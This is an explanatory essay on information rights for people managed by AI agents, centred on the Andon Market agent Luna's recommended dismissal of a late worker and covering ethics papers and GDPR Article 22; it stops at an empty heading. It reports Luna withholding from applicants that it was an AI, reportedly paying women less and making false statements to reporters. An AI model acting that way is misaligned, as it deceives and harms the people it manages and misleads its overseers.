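# What people managed by an AI agent are entitled to see about its decisions

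## Being managed by an AI agent

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools such as email, payments and schedules. Some organisations now let agents hire people, set their shifts, judge their work and recommend dismissing them. The people being managed usually did not help build the agent and do not operate it, so what they know of its decisions depends on what somebody shows them. This is partly a legal matter. Drivers have gone to court in Amsterdam to find out how the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola use software to manage them, and the European Union has adopted a directive that gives platform workers rights to information. It also matters whether a person who receives the information could use it to tell that an agent had gone wrong.

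### The dismissal at Andon Market

On 14 August 2026 the research startup Andon Labs announced that an AI agent it runs had decided to fire a human employee, the first such case the company knew of. TIME reported it the same day in *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026). The agent, Luna, runs on Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, and manages Andon Market, a San Francisco boutique that sells books, candles, prints and games.

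Andon Labs signed a three-year lease and put Luna in charge of setting up a profitable shop there, with a budget of $100,000, a company card and access to the internet. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set prices and hours, advertised jobs on Indeed and interviewed applicants by phone, offering some of them work after a single call of five to 15 minutes. It supervises the store through security cameras, email and a phone line. The staff legally work for Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay. Andon Labs states in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) that it runs businesses like this to expose safety problems before they can do widespread harm.

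Luna wrote an employee handbook six days before the hiring, according to TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising an article in The Decoder. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that, under the handbook's attendance rule, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would bring a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. Andon Labs says the handbook then "disappeared" from Luna's memory. An agent that works for months cannot give the model everything at once, so it saves notes and retrieves them later. A note it never retrieves has no effect on what it does.

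One worker was late to 17 of 23 shifts and, on one of them, was working alone and opened the shop 68 minutes late. Luna, the AI manager, mostly tolerated the lateness. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, recounts that the worker also asked to buy snacks on the company card. Luna agreed, then changed its mind, and the worker bought them anyway. Another time, Luna wrote back "STOP" when the worker announced a trip to the store that would have left the shop unattended.

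Eventually a staff member at Andon Labs stepped in, telling Luna to run "a deep memory search" for its guidelines and to "think about if this [employee] is really the right fit." Luna found the rule and proposed a warning. The staff member replied that the worker had already had formal talks, including a written warning. Luna then reviewed the whole history and recommended dismissal, citing lateness, the breach of spending rules, ignored instructions and general unreliability. As an alternative, it offered a final written warning with a two-week improvement plan. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and dismissed the worker, as Bernama (2026) reported. Luna had advised delivering the news in a conversation, which in practice meant that a human would do it, according to Pirate Wires (2026).

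Andon Labs concedes that it "had to remind her to act", which understates its part in the decision a little. In its first message, the lab reminded Luna of a rule but also asked whether the worker was the right fit, a question managers tend not to ask about people they expect to keep. The second message supplied a fact, and the proposal changed from a warning to a dismissal once Luna had it. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of the lab, says a human boss would probably have fired the worker much sooner, and he may well be right. He also told Inc., in an article The Star carried, that he worries about the future because developers increasingly train models to be ruthless in following goals.

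Press accounts of the case differ on which model was used. The Next Web names Claude Sonnet 4.6, while The Star and TechFeed name Claude Opus 4.8. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that the shop was using Sonnet 4.6 when it opened in April, and a photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)*, from December, shows a screen in the shop with the name Claude Fable 5.2. Andon Labs evidently switches models as new ones appear, so the August model was more likely Opus 4.8, and The Next Web probably named the one used in the spring. TechFeed reports that Luna logged six of the 17 late arrivals and did not mention the other 11, but this figure deserves some caution because the same page dates the shop's opening a year too early.

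The published accounts do not settle whether the worker had received any warnings, which matters because the shop's own rule required a written warning before dismissal. Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers* says Luna gave escalating warnings and extra training over several months, and The Next Web gives much the same account. Goryachev (2026), in *The AI Manager Wrote the Rule*, says Luna gave no warning at all. An earlier instalment of Andon Labs' own series, as relayed by TechFeed, supports this, reporting that Luna and Mona, the agent that runs the lab's café in Stockholm, gave no warnings for 27 unexcused late arrivals between them. Yet the staff member told Luna that a written warning existed, and Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* also says Luna learned of earlier warnings from a human. Someone at the lab may have warned the worker without Luna having any record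 of it, or Luna may have given the warning and lost the note, as it lost the handbook.

The dismissed employee's coworkers also differed in how they felt about their boss. One told Pirate Wires that it was the easiest job he had ever had, under "a damn near non-entity". He was more bothered that the shop wasn't making money; its balance had fallen from $100,000 to $61,200. Ynet quotes workers who called the experience "nauseating" and "disgusting".

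### Managed people, users, deployers and developers

A managed person is someone whose work, pay or job an AI agent directs or judges, and who neither operates nor develops that agent. The dismissed worker was one, and job applicants count too. After the dismissal, Luna recommended a replacement about whom there were several doubts. It failed to reach any of the references but still gave the applicant a paid trial shift and again recommended hiring them. Andon Labs then insisted on at least one checked reference, so from the applicant's side, the boss had said yes twice before someone else added a condition. The applicant did not get the job.

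A user is someone who gives an agent instructions and receives its work. The distinction can be unclear, because the dismissed worker also exchanged messages with Luna, including some about snacks. But the worker could not change Luna's instructions, look into its memory or read what other people told it. The Andon Labs staff member who asked for the memory search could steer Luna in a way the worker could not, and the worker was not part of that exchange.

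Andon Labs is the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent, Luna, to work and is responsible for it. Anthropic is the developer, the organisation that made the model. News reports sometimes call Andon Labs Luna's developer, which is reasonable in ordinary speech because the lab assembled the agent. Andon Labs is also the employer, so a worker would take a grievance to the lab.

Luna told Sherwood News that it seeks a board's sign-off on things like store hours, large spending and policy changes. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post under Luna's name, lists staff schedules among the dozens of daily decisions that mostly happen without human input. An agent's account of how its deployer supervises it is weak evidence, and Luna has made false statements to reporters about simpler things. Still, this account is consistent with the rest of the story. People's hours could change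 with no human involved, while a dismissal got human review, meaning re-examination by a person with the authority to change the decision. The reviewers were hardly independent, since they came from the same small company that had prompted the recommendation.

The deployer, Andon Labs, is also unusual because it had a business reason to publish a detailed account of the dismissal. The Next Web calls it a company whose product is watching agents fail. An ordinary shop would have no such reason. Almost everything the public knows about Luna's reasoning comes from what Andon Labs chose to disclose.

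### How common this is

Algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor, pay, rate or discipline workers, is already routine, with or without an AI agent. Target, which has more than 400,000 workers, uses a points system for lateness, and Walmart and Amazon, whose staff number in the millions, also have points-based attendance policies (Fortune, 2026).

Management by an agent is rare by comparison. At Andon Labs' café, the agent posted the barista listing, screened the CVs, held the phone interviews and made the offer (Fortune, 2026), much as the shop hired its assistants. Both are experiments with a handful of staff. An intermediate case is the human manager who asks an AI system what to do about an employee (Gilman, 2025). The manager is the user, the decision goes out under a human name, and the employee may never find out that an AI system was involved, which makes the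 practice difficult to count.

Agents also hire people for single tasks through existing sites. To get its shop ready, Luna found painters on the review site Yelp, sent an enquiry, gave them instructions by phone and paid them when they had finished, according to Blooloop. It also found a contractor for the furniture and shelving, and tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan, apparently because it chose the wrong country in a menu. A painter hired this way is managed by the agent for a day or two and has no employee handbook. Andon Labs promises guaranteed pay and full legal protection to the people it formally employs, which does not seem to include painters hired for a single job.

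Petersson expects AI to run whole companies and employ humans one day, The Next Web reports. Petersson's business is building such companies, so this is hardly a neutral forecast, but Ynet also found workers and executives worried about the same prospect. Andon Labs does not expect its safeguards to last. In its launch statement, quoted by Blooloop, the company says that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone "for now", and predicts that such guarantees "will be intractable" once humans can no longer stay in the loop.

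### Fixed rules and reasoning in language

In a points system for lateness, each late arrival adds points, and reaching a certain total triggers a certain step. A worker who has the table of points and steps and an attendance record can work out where they stand, and can prove a mistake by redoing the sum.

Fixed systems can still do harm. The Conversation discusses a man named Diallo who lost his job because a previous manager had not renewed his contract on a new computer system. A series of automated systems then carried out his dismissal, which his managers could neither explain nor overrule. But the cause was a single missing entry, which anyone could find by tracing the steps back far enough.

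Luna works differently. It reads text and produces text, and what it recommends depends on which text it has read. The same record of lateness led first to nothing, then to a proposed warning, then to a recommendation of dismissal. The worker had not done anything new between the second step and the third. What had changed was the material in front of the model: at first it lacked the handbook, then it had the handbook, and then it had the handbook and a remark about earlier talks. (The choice of model matters as well, since not every model recommended dismissal when Andon Labs replayed the case on seven of them.)

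An agent can take account of a broken-down bus or a sick child, which a table of points cannot do unless somebody planned for them. But this also means that a worker can know the written rule and the attendance record exactly and still be unable to predict the outcome.

### Error, misalignment and intended harm

When an agent or other software treats somebody badly, the deployer may have intended it. If a retailer chooses to dismiss people who reach a certain number of points, a worker dismissed under that policy has a complaint against the retailer, even if the software counts the points correctly. SHRM's account of Amazon during the pandemic describes both a management decision and a software error. Amazon told warehouse workers to take as much unpaid time off as they needed, then decided to put them on mandatory overtime. Its system for personal leave also jammed and mistakenly sent out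 a large number of notices accusing people of abandoning their jobs, which human resources staff scrambled to undo.

Misaligned behaviour is conduct by an agent that departs from what its deployer intended or authorised. Errors do too, and a workable way to tell the two apart is to ask what would fix the problem. If the agent lacked a fact or lost a file, and behaves as intended once somebody supplies it, the fault was an error. Luna's long neglect of the attendance rule looks like an error, as does its approval of a seven-day run of shifts, which may have breached California labour law. An agent is misaligned when it has what it needs and still works towards something its deployer did not want, or uses means its deployer did not allow.

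Luna's handling of hiring is the closest thing to misalignment at Andon Market. Luna did not always tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked, reasoning that the information would "likely deter good applicants before they even read the role". It knew the relevant fact and withheld it to help fill the vacancy, so a lost file does not explain the omission. Whether this was misaligned in the strict sense depends on what Andon Labs had authorised. If the lab was content with it, the applicants' complaint is against the lab.

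The dismissal came after a long stretch of error by the agent, but it was itself a harm that the deployer accepted rather than misaligned behaviour. Andon Labs asked for the assessment, reviewed the result and acted on it. Petersson said that the lab would step in over an illegal or unethical decision, but did not think this was one. The worker would have seen none of this. A worker could be dismissed in the same short conversation whether the cause was store policy, a lost file or an agent pursuing some aim of its own.

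### Five layers of information

Whether the worker could have told the difference depends on which of five kinds of information were available.

Notice means telling people in advance, in general terms, that an automated system is in use and what it decides. At Andon Market, a full notice would have told the worker before the first shift that an AI agent draws up the schedule, keeps the attendance log and can recommend dismissal, and that people at Andon Labs have the final say. Applicants who did not ask sometimes did not learn even the first of these facts. By August, though, the worker already knew that the boss was an AI agent, so notice would have added nothing.

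The main parameters are the factors that weigh most in an automated system's decisions. The handbook comes close to listing them. Under its rules, lateness counts, and three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days bring a warning. But for a long time the shop did not work this way. Anyone who had watched Luna forgive one late arrival after another had good reason to think the rule no longer applied, and then it took effect again without notice. An accurate list for those weeks would have had to include whether anyone had recently told Luna to look for its own handbook, a factor that an employer seems unlikely to write down.

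A statement of reasons tells one person why a deployer or its system made a particular decision about them. Luna's recommendation would have supplied four grounds, which the worker could have disputed, for instance by pointing out that Luna had approved the snack run before withdrawing approval. The statement would not have had to mention the staff member's messages. A faithful explanation names the factors that actually produced the decision, so it would have to include the remark about earlier talks, because Luna had been ready to go no further than a warning before that remark. An explanation without it would not be faithful, even if all four grounds were true.

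The decision record is the stored trace of a decision, including inputs, instructions, messages, the agent's memory and any human intervention. Here the worker would have found the request for a memory search, the question about fit, the proposed warning, the reply that changed it, and the alternative of a final warning and two more weeks, which a dismissed person would surely want to know about. The record might also show whether a written warning existed and who gave it, which several news organisations disagreed about. A commenter on the forum Hacker News asked for logs that separated human decisions from AI ones, but Luna answered in Andon Market's post with a description of its typical day, which nobody can use to check a dismissal. A worker who wants the record would normally start with an access request, a legal demand for the personal data that an organisation holds about them and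 for information on how it uses that data.

Pooled records combine data from many workers so that somebody can test for patterns. Luna and Mona approved all 26 requests for time off that they received and left 27 late arrivals unpunished, which suggests they were generally lenient. The dismissal therefore looks like an exception, and the worker might fairly have asked what made this case different. Apparently, the difference was that a human raised it. A pool with so few employees cannot prove much, but it can reveal patterns that no single file contains. Luna was paying female employees less, according to an April headline on the San Francisco news site SFist, to which Barmann links. No woman could have found this in her own record, because it would have shown only her own wage.

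## Why managed people might be owed information

An employer could treat its staff well and tell them nothing, so the claim that deployers owe managed people information needs a separate justification. Philosophers have offered several, mostly for decisions by banks, courts and welfare offices. Four of them also apply to work under an AI agent, though they support different layers of information and some are weaker when the employer is a private company.

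Much of the discussion starts from *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022), a paper by the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh that treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do. To qualify, the limit must protect an important and widely shared interest that is under threat, protect it better than the alternatives would, and impose only burdens that everyone affected could reasonably accept. The interest here is "informed self-advocacy", the ability to put one's case to decision-makers, hold them to account for mistakes and adjust one's behaviour to their rules.

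### Contesting a decision

1. A person should be able to challenge a decision that seriously affects their work, pay or job.
2. Nobody can challenge a decision effectively without knowing its grounds.
3. So a deployer owes managed people the grounds of such decisions.

In 2009 Washington, D.C. introduced IMPACT, a complex, proprietary model for scoring teachers, and used the scores to help decide whom to fire. Teachers who lost their jobs could not find anyone to tell them why. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher who had lost colleagues, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it was unable to explain. Without an explanation, a dismissed teacher who suspected that the score was wrong could not have identified the error.

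The argument supports giving people a statement of reasons. Stewart (2026) argues in *Beyond Explanation* that reasons alone are not enough. A loan applicant who is told that her credit history is insufficient cannot check whether the lender read her data correctly or how it treated similar applicants. Stewart collected 168 legal cases from 2012 to 2025 about automated decisions. Among the cases that had ended, claimants who got no evidence about the system won 1 of 11, and those who got at least some won 101 of 109.

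This gap is weaker evidence than it looks. Stewart warns that it almost certainly reflects which cases reach court and which claimants obtain evidence. The coding also contributes. Stewart coded all the borderline cases alone, recording partial access if the claimants could make a specific, testable claim about the system and no access if their claims stayed general. People with specific claims probably have better cases to begin with. Even so, someone who has reasons but no records can do little except disagree, which supports giving a dismissed worker the decision record as well as the reasons.

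Vredenburgh describes the opposite case. Kyle Behm applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013, took a personality test for each, and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, used the score to file a discrimination complaint. Most applicants do not have a lawyer for a father, and would not know that a low score could be grounds for a complaint unless they were told why the employer thought the test relevant. Someone contesting a dismissal therefore needs both the reasons and the record behind them.

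Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, would rather judge automated decisions by their results. In a complex system, nobody may be able to find the factors that made the difference. Taylor also thinks that asking a machine for its reasons is a mistake, like asking a cloud why it rained. If a system consistently favours the rich or produces racist results, that is enough to condemn it. On this approach, an employer could check whether its agent dismisses more women than men without understanding any single dismissal.

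The cloud comparison fits a credit-scoring model better than it fits Luna, the agent at Andon Market, which applied a written rule and wrote down its reasons. (Whether an agent's written reasons match what caused its decision is a separate problem.) Reviewing outcomes also requires many cases, and Andon Market dismissed one person. Even in a firm with thousands of staff, a worker cannot learn from a good overall record whether their own case was one of the mistakes. Buijsman (2026) argues similarly in *Accuracy is not all you need!* that a system can be acceptable overall and still get individual cases wrong, and that a person needs to know the reasoning to dispute it.

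Buijsman also doubts that an accurate system leads to accurate decisions, because a human usually makes the decision with the system's help. He cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with help from an AI system. Recruiters whose system was right 85% of the time did worse and put in less effort than those whose system was right 75% of the time. This is a good reason to be wary when a deployer says that a human checked the agent's work. But it supports giving explanations to the checker rather than to the applicant, and Buijsman concedes that the usual explanation methods have barely improved people's performance in experiments.

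### Planning a working life

1. People have a strong interest in directing their own working lives.
2. Under rules they cannot easily escape, they can do so only if they know in advance what the rules are and how to satisfy them.
3. So a deployer owes managed people the rules in advance.

Vredenburgh compares opaque institutions to the court in Kafka's *The Trial*, where Josef K. never learns the rules and so has no chance to follow them. Workers face a milder version of this when, for example, they have to decide whether to rent a flat an hour from the shop without knowing what happens to staff whose train is late. Vredenburgh adds that planning months ahead makes sense only for people who can rely on getting mistakes corrected, so people who cannot contest decisions cannot plan very well either.

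The planning argument supports giving people notice and the main parameters. It supports disclosing the decision record much less, because people making plans need to know what generally leads to a good result, and the history of one past decision may be a poor guide to that. For example, the person choosing a flat would learn little from the log of a colleague's dismissal.

Cordasco and Véliz, writing in the *Journal of Business Ethics* in 2026, argue that the interest in self-advocacy cannot support a general right to explanation. To advocate for themselves, people need explanations that are true and open to checking. But in many decisions, the decision-maker has to discover the criteria along the way. A shop hiring its first manager may not know what it is looking for until it has met a few candidates. Requiring true and checkable explanations makes such decisions worse, and they find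 a similar trade-off in AI systems. They accept that fuller explanations are sometimes due on grounds of legality, fairness or trust.

This objection is serious for hiring and promotion, and for agents in general, because much of an agent's usefulness comes from weighing things that nobody thought to list. It is less convincing for a dismissal over lateness, where the employer can write down a rule. Vredenburgh sorts cases by what is at stake. The decision-maker should not use an opaque procedure if a decision seriously harms people or withholds something they are entitled to, and they cannot learn how to comply. More abstract explanations are enough for decisions that hand out benefits. Vredenburgh leaves open how many labour-market decisions the right covers.

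If decisions were sorted this way, Luna could still use judgement to choose between applicants, but it could recommend dismissing someone only on grounds stated in the handbook. A deployer could also allow its agent to be more lenient than the written rule but never harsher, so the agent could still excuse someone who was late because their bus broke down.

### Answering for power

Elizabeth Anderson, in *Private Government* (2017), argues that employers govern their workers. They give orders and punish disobedience, and the people under them have little say and little standing to demand an account. If so, the reasons for making governments answer to citizens may apply at work as well. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, sets out those reasons for AI systems. Applied to a deployer, the argument runs:

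1. A deployer that directs people through an agent has power over them.
2. Power over people is generally permissible only if those who hold it have a right to it and follow proper rules in using it.
3. Power cannot meet this condition in secret, because people must be able to find out who holds it and how they use it.
4. So the deployer has to be able to explain how its agent decides and on whose authority.

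The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Lazar imagines a town that secretly picks 1,000 litter constables at random and keeps no record of the choice. The next day they start ordering people to pick up rubbish, but none of them can prove they are allowed to. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give them any authority. An employee who gets a message from an agent changing Thursday's shift is in a similar position to someone stopped by one of these constables, because the employee may not know whether the employer lets the agent make that kind of change.

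Lazar proposes an audit trail that shows who authorised a decision and what each person contributed, because complicated software makes both easy to hide. At Andon Market, the trail would lead to the staff member who asked Luna whether the worker was the right fit. The authority argument therefore supports giving notice, disclosing the main parameters and keeping an inspectable record of the decision.

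Lazar, however, thinks the powerful owe explanations mainly to the political community and only secondarily to the person affected, so a labour inspector, rather than the worker, might be the one who asks for them. The powerful need to be able to explain their systems when asked, which is a lighter duty than sending everyone a statement of reasons. On Anderson's view of the workplace, employers would owe explanations more directly to workers, because the people an employer governs are its own staff.

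A common objection is that human managers explain very little. Many dismiss people with a few vague words, and what they do say may be a rationalisation. Lazar replies that an institution can account for a decision without knowing what anyone was thinking. It can say which procedure it followed, what evidence it used, whether it treated similar cases alike and who approved the result. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making* (2021), go further, describing two kinds of situation in which algorithms should meet a higher standard than people. Stewart offers reasons that apply quite well to work. Lawyers can cross-examine a manager, and one system may repeat the same decision across thousands of cases. Vredenburgh's argument also covers opaque bureaucracies that use no computers, so if human managers explain too little, they should probably explain more.

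A harder objection to answer is that an employer is a private party whose workers agreed to the job and may leave it. Lazar distinguishes companies that govern on the public's behalf, as online platforms do when they enforce copyright law, from companies that only operate with the public's permission. The second group includes most firms with ordinary market power. They must still show that they are authorised to act as they do, but Lazar accepts that they may not have to meet the standards of fair procedure. This is a large concession, because an ordinary shop belongs in the second group.

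Lazar holds that consent counts only when people have a reasonable alternative. Most people need a wage, but many could work for a different employer. A painter an agent hires for two days can turn down the next job. A shop assistant has less choice in a town where every large retailer uses the same agent. So Lazar's premises alone make a fairly weak case against an ordinary employer, and the argument depends on Anderson being right that employment is a form of government.

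### Noticing what the deployer misses

1. Managed people know facts about their work that the deployer and its agent lack.
2. Some of these facts would reveal that the agent has made a mistake or done something the deployer did not authorise.
3. People can make the connection only if they can see some of what the agent relied on or did.
4. So the deployer has a reason to show them.

This conclusion is weaker than the others because it gives a deployer a reason to show people information but doesn't establish a duty to do so. A deployer that accepts its agent's mistakes might decline. The reason becomes more like a duty when the mistakes harm the workers themselves.

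Vredenburgh notes that knowledge is dispersed in large organisations, so the people who make the rules know little about the circumstances of those who live under them. Robodebt, Australia's automated system for reclaiming welfare payments, for example, spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year and looked for fortnights in which they appeared to have earned too much to qualify. As a result, people with seasonal or irregular work received demands for money they did not owe. Because they knew when they had worked, they could correct the mistakes once campaigners had publicised the method, without an account of how the system had handled their own case.

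The dispute over whether the Andon Market worker had received a written warning has the same structure. The worker was well placed to know. If the lab had shown the worker the staff member's remark about it before deciding, it could have tested the claim at almost no cost. This supports showing people the inputs to decisions about them, along with the main parameters. (How often people do notice an agent misbehaving is an empirical question.)

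Somebody needs pooled records to detect patterns across a workforce. Stewart gives the example of iTutorGroup, which paid $365,000 to settle a case brought by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission after its hiring software had filtered out older applicants. The commission could show this only by comparing results across many people.

Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale object that rights of this kind put the work on the wrong person. They first made the case in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017). Their follow-up, *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), observes that privacy rights have long placed an unreasonable burden on the average individual, and warns of a "transparency fallacy", in which people receive information but only the illusion of a remedy. A shift worker who is sent a few hundred pages of an agent's messages has in effect been given a lot of unpaid work. *Bridging the Transparency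 Gap* (2023) takes from their work the further worry that the law could end up permitting poor automated decisions so long as the people affected get some sort of explanation.

Vredenburgh accepts that people can't realistically do all this alone, and would have institutions provide free experts and advocates. Union representatives already do something similar when they explain a manager's policy to staff and then argue against it. An expert who hears from many workers can also spot patterns that each of them would miss. Edwards and Veale would keep individual rights and add impact assessments and agencies that act on people's behalf. Gillis and Simons prefer accountability for whole systems to technical explanations for isolated individuals. The objection is a good reason to change who reads the records, but not to keep them closed.

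### Doubts about the right itself

Some philosophers think there is usually no right to an explanation. In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) consider a right to have a specific bureaucratic decision explained, a right based on the idea that public decisions need publicly acceptable reasons, and a right to have a whole automated system explained. They argue that each is superfluous, impossible to satisfy or a poor way of getting what people want. They grant that an explanation is sometimes the only way to catch an unjustified decision about one person, but they think such cases are too rare and scattered to support anything as weighty as a right.

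The claim about rarity may be right for automated decisions in general, but it seems to fit employment badly, because dismissals often depend on facts about one person. Disagreements over whether somebody received a warning are common in workplaces, and no statistics about the agent would resolve them.

Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) argue in *All you need is…. justification* that algorithms should show why a decision is correct, which they think matters more than how the algorithm reached it. Lateness might justify dismissing the Andon Market worker, whatever prompted the decision. But such a justification could leave out everything that humans said to Luna. Lazar makes a similar point against this general approach: showing that a decision was good does not show that the right people made it in the right way.

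Grant, Behrends and Basl argue in *What We Owe to Decision-Subjects* (2023) that decision-makers owe people proper consideration, and that some uses of automated systems fall short. A decision-maker may fail someone by, for instance, ignoring available evidence or relying on evidence that is morally wrong to use. Suppose an employee writes to an agent that her bus has broken down, and the agent loses the message and marks her absent. It has not considered her case properly, and an accurate log of the lost message does not correct that. On this view, information is useful for checking whether her case was properly considered, but a deployer that has disclosed everything may still owe her a new decision.

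### What disclosure costs

Workers who know a rule can satisfy it without doing what it is meant to encourage. A worker who knew Andon Market's lateness rule, for instance, could be late twice a month without a warning. Lazar concedes that this sometimes makes secrecy necessary, as when businesses would exploit a search engine's ranking method. He suggests explaining such systems to the public's representatives instead. Vredenburgh would tell people what causes good results and say less about the proxies that a system measures. A university ranking that counts sports facilities, for example, encourages universities to build gyms, whether or not their students end up better off. Both philosophers argue from examples, and neither measured how much gaming follows disclosure.

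People can exploit an agent in more ways than a table of points, because it reads what staff write to it. Someone who studied its record might learn which phrases get a day off approved. That is a fair reason to be more careful with detailed records than with rules. Still, a worker who learns the lateness rule and starts arriving on time has done what the employer wanted. A deployer that warns about gaming may also have other motives for secrecy. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019), point out that partial disclosure lets the decision-maker choose what people see, and that it may choose in its own interest. They add that fuller disclosure eventually risks revealing the whole model, which firms will resist to protect their intellectual property.

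Disclosure can also expose other workers. If a worker asks why she was fired for lateness when her late colleagues were not, a truthful answer may reveal a colleague's hospital appointment or sick child. Removing names does little good in a small shop, where everyone knows who was away in March. An agent's record makes this worse than an ordinary personnel file would, because a single note in its memory may describe everybody on a shift. The person asking also cannot consent to the exposure on her colleagues' behalf. Lazar makes this point about people who share data online, arguing that nobody has the authority to accept such harms for someone else.

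One way to limit the exposure is to give the records to an outside expert or a union representative, who reports only the pattern. Another, which Stewart proposes, is to let people test a system with altered inputs. The dismissed worker could submit the same file with two fewer late arrivals, or without the remark about earlier talks, and see whether the recommendation changed. This would require nobody else's data, but it also would not show how the agent had treated anyone else. The test would be less reliable for an agent than for a credit score, because an agent can answer the same question differently on different occasions and the test would have to reproduce what was in its memory when it made the recommendation.

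Explanations also cost money. Vredenburgh argues that simple ones are cheap but may be too crude to use, while explanations tailored to each person are useful but expensive, and would require the deployer to collect even more data about its staff. Vredenburgh proposes explaining the general rules and providing experts to help people apply them, which states and companies might both have to fund. British guidance already expects employers to have clear disciplinary rules and to record their reasons for acting, which suggests that they can afford this kind of explanation. Taylor expects the cost to be much higher, because a full right to explanation would demand more openness than anyone ever asked of bank managers and would mean overhauling whole industries.

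An AI agent's stored messages and notes already contain much of the record of its decisions, so the deployer can often produce that record cheaply. The main expense is paying people to remove co-workers' details and read what is left. That seems reasonable for a dismissal but would be excessive for each of the dozens of small decisions an agent makes in a day. For those, the deployer could publish the rules in advance and owe a fuller account only when something looks wrong, which would cost less. Vredenburgh finds this pattern in American discrimination law, where a suspicious statistical difference obliges an employer to justify its hiring practice.

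### A fair schedule and an unfair one

In a hypothetical shop with 20 staff, an agent draws up the weekly schedule. Over a year, everyone works about the same number of nights and weekends, and everyone's requests for time off succeed equally often. But nobody, including the deployer, can say why a particular person got the Tuesday night shift.

This schedule would be acceptable under Taylor's approach. The person working on Tuesday has little to contest, but they can know this only by seeing everyone's figures, so a pooled tally of nights and weekends would be more useful to them than a statement of reasons. To plan the week, they need to see the schedule early and have a way to swap shifts, and an explanation of the Tuesday shift would help little with that.

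Lazar would be less satisfied, because a fair result that nobody can explain may be an accident, and a small change in the agent's inputs could upset it. Lazar also holds that people who cannot tell whether others are treating them as equals do not really have equality. The tally answers the second worry quite well, but the first only in part. Buijsman helps somewhat by arguing that humans can sometimes explain a decision even when they cannot explain the system that supported it. A manager who reviews the schedule and defends it by the even count of nights has given a real explanation of it, though not of what happened inside the model. That seems enough for a schedule, but it would not be enough for a dismissal, which an even count cannot justify.

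Suppose a second shop tells its agent to give the fewest hours to anyone who asked for time off the month before. The deployer publishes the rule, truthfully explains to all the workers how the agent calculated their hours, and opens the full record to them.

These workers can plan, but the better they understand the rule, the less they will dare to ask for a day off. They also have what they need to contest the rule, but nowhere to take a challenge. Stewart notes that a challenge can still fail after a person has the evidence, because there may be no body to hear it, no standard for judging it, or no consequence if it succeeds. Vredenburgh agrees that an explanation cannot overturn a decision without an appeals process. The disclosure does establish who is responsible, because the record shows that the deployer gave the instruction and the agent followed it. The workers have no misaligned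 behaviour to detect. A review of outcomes would also find the uneven hours, but they would stay uneven unless somebody could make the deployer change its rule.

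## When a decision counts as automated

In the European Union, a worker who thinks software has treated them unfairly can complain to a data protection authority or go to court. Their chances of success depend a good deal on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way.

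### The conditions in Article 22

An analysis on Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law site, divides the article into three conditions, all of which a case must meet.

There must be a decision about an individual, such as dismissing a driver or refusing somebody a loan. A pay policy for a whole workforce doesn't qualify, though applying it to one person may. It is less clear whether a score or recommendation counts as a decision when somebody else acts on it.

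The decision must also be based solely on automated processing. This includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things like a person's reliability. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a Dutch commentary on the Uber and Ola cases, summarises the guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted on human involvement. Under those guidelines, human involvement counts only if it is more than symbolic and comes from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. An employer therefore cannot escape Article 22 just by having someone click "approve", although a literal reading of "solely" would allow it.

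Finally, the decision must have legal effects, such as ending a contract, or similarly significant ones, such as cutting off most of a person's income. Many small decisions may qualify together. In a related case about access to data, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber's pricing affected drivers considerably. TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling brought to Amsterdam* quotes the judges describing "successive decisions" that determine what a driver can earn.

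An employer may still fully automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An employer that relies on a contract or consent must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that, outside these exceptions, Article 22 is a ban that applies even if the person does not invoke it. This matters because many people do not know their rights. A survey by the Dutch data protection authority found that nearly two in five residents did not know they had a right to human intervention, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

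### Why the right to an explanation depends on it

A worker who wants to know how software reached a decision relies mainly on the right of access in Article 15 of the GDPR. Under it, an organisation must tell people whether it makes automated decisions about them of the kind covered by Article 22 and, "at least in those cases", give them meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences.

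Lawyers disagree about whether "those cases" are all automated decisions, including ones in which a human took part, or only those that meet every condition of Article 22. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal chose the narrow reading in 2023. It accepted that the Dutch text could also cover partly automated decisions, but thought the English and French versions ruled this out. Metikoš replies that both versions also allow the broad reading, and points out that Austria's regulator granted a request in 2020 even though the decision was not fully automated. He still finds the court's view understandable because the drafting is so unclear.

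On the narrow reading, an employer that puts a human between its software and the decision owes the worker much less. This makes some sense because the worker can in principle ask the human, but the human may not know why the software picked out this worker, and then the worker has nobody to ask. The worker still has the ordinary right to a copy of their personal data, which is useful but does not necessarily show how the software used the data.

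### Uber and the four drivers

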